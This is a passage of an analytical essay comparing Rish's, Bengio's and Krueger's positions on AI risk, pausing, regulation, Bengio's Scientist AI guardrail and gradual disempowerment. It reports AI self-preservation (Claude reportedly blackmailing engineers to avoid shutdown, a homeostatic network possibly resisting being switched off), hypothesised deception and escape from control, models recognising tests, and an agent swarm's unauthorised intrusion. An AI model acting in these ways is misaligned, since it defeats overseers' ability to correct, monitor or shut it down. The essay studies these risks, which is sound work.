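Rish's case against stopping comes from a science fiction story. In her December 2023 talk, she described herself as "more like a techno-optimist" and called Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" a blueprint for the future after the singularity, the point where technology starts to change faster than people can follow. Stiegler's heroine accepts one useful technology after another until her mind can travel the galaxy. There she learns that some other civilizations that reached the singularity perished because they went too fast and were careless.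 In others, as Rish retold the story in 2024, governments became so scared of the dangers that they stifled progress, and the civilization slowly died out. The civilizations that survived went ahead cautiously but without fear.

This is hard to fault as a description of an attitude, but it has two weaknesses as an argument about policy. Stiegler decided which civilizations in his story would survive, and the argument compares recklessness with permanent stagnation, which someone who wants to slow AI down for ten years isn't proposing.

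The harm from delaying advanced AI by ten years depends on figures that nobody knows well, so the ones below are invented to illustrate which factors matter. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from a cause other than AI, such as a pandemic, and advanced AI would eliminate that danger, the delay lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. If AI would also prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the delay means another 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of everyone alive.

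Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction from AI by more than about 1.7 percentage points. If the whole risk is only 1%, as Belrose and Pope estimate, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe. At a risk of 10%, it is worthwhile if the extra time removes more than about a sixth of that risk. Giving weight to future generations makes extinction matter more, which lowers the threshold towards one percentage point.

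The claim that stopping is about as dangerous as recklessness depends mostly on the size of the risk, which the two camps dispute. It also needs evidence on how quickly AI would deliver its benefits and how much a delay would improve safety. A pause might improve safety very little if developers did no safety research during it, or if only the most careful of them observed it. To argue that a pause would lead to the dying civilizations in the story, Rish would also have to show that temporary limits tend to become permanent.

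In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) recalls that he and his colleagues were "a little frightened" when they saw where scaling was heading. He later co-founded Anthropic, and he writes that he is still worried. His example suggests that fear doesn't necessarily stop people from developing AI, but it doesn't show whether fear makes them careful enough.

### Regulation and the few companies that can afford scale

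Rish has a practical reason to dislike strict rules, since she works in a less well-funded part of the field. Soon after Jared Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, she invited him to join an application for time on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, and mentioned 40,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI training). By her account, he thanked her and said he already had some GPUs.

Her group and its partners applied for government machines anyway, as physicists had long done. In 2023 they got about six million GPU hours on Summit, another supercomputer at the same laboratory. They used the time to build RedPajama-INCITE 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, with Stanford, the company Together and others. She said the model was state of the art "for a week". She acknowledges that this success was limited, because a company with enough money can do whatever an open project does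 at a larger scale and get a better model. "I don't know how to successfully compete with OpenAI yet," she told the audience.

Her worry that a few companies will hold the most advanced AI looks reasonable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) comparable to OpenAI's closed one. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had new closed models that did significantly better than their predecessors. Chatham House, a British policy institute, calls concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI and says only wider access to the technology can reduce it.

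Many people who share the worry about concentrated power want more regulation, though. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira that he is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue AI but concerned about a handful of companies having extremely powerful systems. He wants taxes and regulation to keep them in check. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* includes avoiding concentrated power as one of its five themes and calls for criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. According to Mila, its founder Yoshua Bengio and the researcher Kate Crawford also discussed regulating the industry to avoid concentration.

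Rules can be strict for large developers and leave small ones alone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text). For RedPajama-INCITE 7B, which trained on about a trillion tokens, that gives

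6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²²

This is some 240 times below the threshold, so a rule aimed at the frontier could miss Rish's own models by a wide margin.

Regulation could still affect her indirectly. Her lab's continual pretraining depends on good open models, and the lab would have less to build on if regulators discouraged companies from releasing large ones. The argument for discouraging such releases is that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a dangerous model would stay available to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* recommends "selective openness", between fully open and fully closed release, partly to keep safe openness possible later, when models may be more capable and harder to govern. That seems closer to caution without fear than releasing everything or nothing.

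### Can a network that waits for input act on its own?

Rish has given one technical reason to be less afraid of current systems. Brains are always active, while a transformer runs only when given input. In 2023, she said that without such internal activity, AI systems are "much less capable of doing things on their own", though she added that this was "just an opinion".

It was a fair opinion at the time, when AI agents tended to lose their way after a few steps. But an agent consists of more than a network. Software runs the network in a loop:

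aₜ = f(sₜ)
sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the model f reads the record so far, sₜ, and chooses an action, aₜ. The software carries out the action, adds it and its result, oₜ, to the record, and runs the model again. The weights of f never change, and the network is idle between calls, but the whole system has feedback and a memory, and it can run for as long as someone pays for the computing power.

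By October 2025, Clark was describing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as excellent at this kind of long-running work. He added that it showed many more signs of situational awareness, sometimes seeming to act as though it knew it was a tool.

None of this strictly refutes Rish, because she was making a comparison. A large network with constant internal activity might be more independent still, but nobody has built one to check. Her point also holds in the sense that somebody has to start an agent and give it a task. But once started, an agent can evidently work for a long time by itself without constant internal activity, so the lack of such activity offers little reassurance about safety.

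This is also in tension with her interest in moving beyond transformers to networks that have such internal activity, which she expresses in *AI & Scale* and elsewhere. If internal activity makes systems more able to act on their own, her program would remove one of the limits she sees in today's models, and otherwise she has less reason to want it.

Rish could reply that she wants autonomous systems because they would be useful, and that safety research should keep pace with them. But a network that also had to maintain its own internal balance, as in her homeostasis proposal, might therefore resist being switched off. She proposed no safeguard against that in either talk.

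## How her views compare with those of Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger

Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger have both sounded far more alarmed about AI than Rish. Bengio, who is also a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He wants to build AI that has no drive to survive. Krueger, who did graduate work with Bengio and co-wrote the BNSL paper with Rish, would prefer that nobody build more advanced AI for now.

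### Bengio's change of mind

In an appeal to fellow researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Bengio admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed his mind. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). He said that six months would not be enough, "but we have to start somewhere". In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he added that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but progress had been unexpectedly fast.

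In May 2023, Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement. Other signatories include Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rish isn't among the several hundred names that the center displays first, but she may still have signed it.

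Bengio has since gone further. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists him among more than 1,500 people who want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

Bengio made his technical argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper with a dozen colleagues. They argue that the danger comes from agency, the ability to plan and act in pursuit of goals. Companies are trying to build agents that can do almost anything a person can, using training methods that may give those agents goals nobody chose. A capable enough agent could deceive people to achieve those goals and permanently escape human control. Since nobody knows how to rule this out, Bengio and his colleagues recommend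 building powerful systems that aren't agents.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains how an unwanted goal could arise. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a model that is good at finding effective actions may find these too, even if nobody asked for them. Bengio offers this as a hypothesis about behavior and does not claim that the model is conscious.

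His alternative is "Scientist AI", which has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data and gives each one a probability using Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) · P(D | T)

Here T is a theory and D is the data. The second part, an inference machine, answers a question x by averaging over the theories:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(y | x, T) · P(T | D)

where y is a possible answer. The system has no goals of its own, and its developers would not train it to please or persuade anyone. Scientists could use it to speed up their research. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents: the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if that probability is too high.

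Suppose an agent asks to run a program, and Scientist AI has two theories about what the program does. The first is 90% likely and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. The second is 10% likely and implies a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the program (all these numbers are invented). A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the chance of harm at 0.1% and let the program run.

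Rish uses the same rule to argue for scale, because with enough data the evidence outweighs a designer's assumptions. The guardrail matters most where the evidence does not yet outweigh them, as in situations no AI has been in before.

Somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in the same kind of software loop used for language models and asking it at each step which action would best achieve some goal. Bengio accepts a version of this problem. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons". A guardrail also has to predict the effects of the agent's plans, which may be difficult if the agent is more capable than the guardrail.

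### Confidence in the method, alarm about the race

Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop this approach. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. By January 2026, he was telling Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to solve the problem. He said his work at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, though he credited no single breakthrough. He admitted that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share this confidence.

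His public warnings nevertheless became more urgent that autumn. OpenAI had disclosed that in July a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he compared the challenge of AI to that of nuclear weapons and called for treaties. The next day, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million.

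A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that governments license the most advanced AI and require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and in October he urged employees who put safety first to leave those companies. CBS News quoted his latest warning, from November, in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

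Bengio can be both optimistic and alarmed because he thinks a safe method exists but doubts that companies will wait for it. In October he wrote that LawZero lacks time and people. His optimism is weak support for Rish's preference for pressing ahead, because it depends on developers choosing a different kind of AI from the one most of them are building.

### Survival as an advantage or a danger

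Rish wants systems that can learn and work autonomously, and she has suggested that a stake in their own survival might make them more intelligent. Bengio wants AI systems to have neither autonomy nor such a stake. Neither proposal was a reply to the other.

Rish's and Bengio's ideas are compatible. Bengio said in 2023 that AI systems might eventually face a kind of evolutionary pressure to behave selfishly, as animals do (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*). If both are right, the same drive would make a system more capable and harder to switch off.

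Experiments could help decide between the two positions. If a Scientist AI matched the best agents on tasks far from its training data, that would count against Rish's suggestion, because it would have done so without having anything at stake. If it performed much worse than they did, Bengio's approach would still be safer, but companies would have less reason to adopt it.

A series of increasingly capable agents that showed no growing tendency to protect themselves would be evidence against Bengio's view. Rish's forecasting method suits this question because researchers could measure how often models of different sizes resist shutdown and see how the rate changes with size. One existing result favors Bengio. Goldman recalls that in some test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. But a few scenarios with one model can't show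 a trend, and models that recognize tests could distort the measurements.

### Krueger and the gradual loss of influence

Krueger returned to Montreal after being a professor at Cambridge. He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. In 2023 he joined the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute but soon left, partly because he thought its safety testing provided false assurance. He then founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence.

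In two 2026 interviews with Mattila, reported in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger said that human extinction is "more likely than not" on the current path. He expects superhuman AI within about four years and superhuman robotics within another four. His most concrete scenario begins with companies automating every step of industry, from mining to manufacturing, until machines can build more machines without human help. By then AI may also run governments and security forces. People could still shut AI down in principle, as they could stop burning fossil fuels, but so many would profit from it that they would struggle to act together. Krueger concedes that the details are hard to predict.

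*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper Krueger co-wrote, argues that people could also lose control without any AI turning against them. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labor and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits.

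The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. A firm that insists on human decisions will lose to competitors that don't. According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and making each AI do what its designer intends would not be enough.

In the milder version, people keep getting richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy and AI systems direct 5%, and the human part grows by 2% a year while the AI part grows by 20%. After 20 years, people have 49% more than at the start but direct only 42% of the economy. After 30 years, they have 81% more and direct 13%. These growth rates are invented, but the example shows why ordinary measures of prosperity could miss the change. In the harsher version,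 AI activity bids up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that technological progress will be uninterrupted. The growth rates above depend on the same assumption, and a few decades of slower progress would give institutions more time to adapt. Mattila suggested to Krueger that democratic governments could share out the gains, perhaps through a universal basic income, and keep people in control. Krueger worries that the people who gain most will be those who let AI make their decisions, so they will own the wealth without really directing it. That is plausible for a business under competitive pressure but less obvious for a democracy, where voters may notice what is happening while they can still stop it.

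Krueger proposes getting rid of giant AI data centers, recent AI chips and the means of making more. People would keep their ordinary computers, and researchers would use the time gained to work on the technical and social problems. He prefers this to requiring human approval for important decisions, because he expects any advanced AI to have an open-source version within about a year, and enforcing the requirement would then mean monitoring everyone's computer. Mattila replies that a ban on advanced AI would also give governments extraordinary power over information and private companies. Chip factories and data centers are easier to inspect than laptops, but a government that could close them could also decide who was exempt.

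### What separates two co-authors

Rish and Krueger could write the BNSL paper together because its formula is compatible with both their views. It describes behavior that gets worse with scale and behavior that improves equally well.

Rish and Krueger differ over how far to trust the measurements. Rish sees forecasting as a way to develop capabilities and alignment together. Krueger thinks safety testing is too immature to rely on, and he points to models that can detect when they are being tested. Their joint paper partly supports him, since it acknowledges that nobody can predict what lies beyond a distant sharp break. Rish sees that limit as a reason to collect better data, but Krueger thinks alignment might take decades to solve, so in his view better data may come too late.

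A scaling law also predicts the behavior of a model, whereas gradual disempowerment happens to a society. People could lose influence over their governments even if every model passed its tests. Researchers might track some of this over time, for instance through labor's share of national income, but they couldn't predict it from model size alone, because it depends on how people use the models.

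Rish and Krueger also judge the merging of people and machines differently. In "The Gentle Seduction", which Rish takes as her blueprint, merging with technology step by step turns out well. Krueger described nearly the same process to Mattila as a danger. He said people under competitive pressure might add AI to their brains and let it make their decisions, then wonder a few years later why they should keep the original brain. Rish sees a hybrid of person and machine as a goal, while Krueger asks how freely people would choose it if the alternative was to become unemployable.

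Their disagreement about stopping depends mostly on the size of the risk. Using the earlier invented figures for the harm from delay, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it removes more than about a thirtieth of a 50% risk. A 30-year delay, which does roughly three times the harm, would have to remove only about a tenth of that risk. So Krueger's policy follows fairly easily from his estimate, and someone who accepts the optimists' 1% has little reason to support it. But Rish's fear of stagnation applies more strongly to Krueger's proposal than to a six-month pause, because he wants the world to wait until it has answered the technical and social questions "to our satisfaction", and he allows that alignment may be effectively unsolvable for current kinds of AI.

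### The three on the same questions

Rish's positions in the table date from 2022 to 2025, while most of Bengio's and Krueger's date from 2026, after AI agents had caused serious incidents. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect when each of them spoke.

| Question | Rish | Bengio | Krueger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe? | Gave no probability in her 2023 or 2024 talk | Gave no probability in his UN speech, but called the dangers "real and imminent" | Extinction is more likely than not on the current path |
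| Should development slow down? | No, it should continue with caution but without fear | Yes, with licensing and treaties | Yes, by removing AI data centers and advanced chips |
| Should safety and capability research advance together? | Yes | Only if developers prove safety before training and deployment | No, safety and social questions come first |
| Should powerful models be open? | Favors wide access, and her group helped build an open model | Did not address this in his UN speech | Stated no policy to Mattila, but expects open versions within about a year |
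| What does alignment consist of? | Behavior that matches human intentions and values, learned partly through correction | Honest prediction by a system without hidden goals | AI and social institutions that both serve what people want |

On the third question, Bengio is closer to Rish than he appears in the table. He intends Scientist AI to be safe and also useful enough to speed up science, so working on it advances both aims. Unlike Rish, he wants other developers to meet a standard of proof before they go ahead.

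If open models keep catching up with closed ones, Rish's hope of wider access to AI becomes more realistic. But the spread of open models also makes Krueger doubt that governments could control how people use advanced AI once it exists. Bengio's standard would probably restrict open releases in practice, because nobody could withdraw a released model if the proof of its safety turned out to be wrong.

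### Other views at Mila

Opinion at Mila extends beyond the views of these three. In July 2023, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, all affiliated with Mila, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google published an essay criticizing the two open letters. According to the summary on Noema's author page for Lajoie, they warned that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from addressing the harm AI does to society today.

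The three Mila researchers said in a later interview that they supported research on extinction risk but opposed making it a global priority. Richards would have backed the May 2023 statement if it had said only that researchers need to consider the risk. He thought politicians who heard a long list of dangers would remember extinction and forget, for example, that biased models shouldn't decide who gets a mortgage.

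Richards also distrusts probability estimates like those on which Krueger and the optimists disagree. He compared them to a poll of paleontologists on the color of a dinosaur, which would produce a number without adding any knowledge. That is a fair criticism of any precise figure, including 1%. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy and decide how much caution is enough.

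Richards sounds more like Rish on what would be lost by stopping AI development. He said that limiting industrial development too early would have sacrificed much of its benefit, and that the same is true of AI. He compared AI risk in 2023 to climate science in the 1970s, before the data were clear, but said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence became as strong as it was for climate change around 2000. In the meantime, he and his colleagues suggested policies that both camps could support, such as mandatory audits of AI systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
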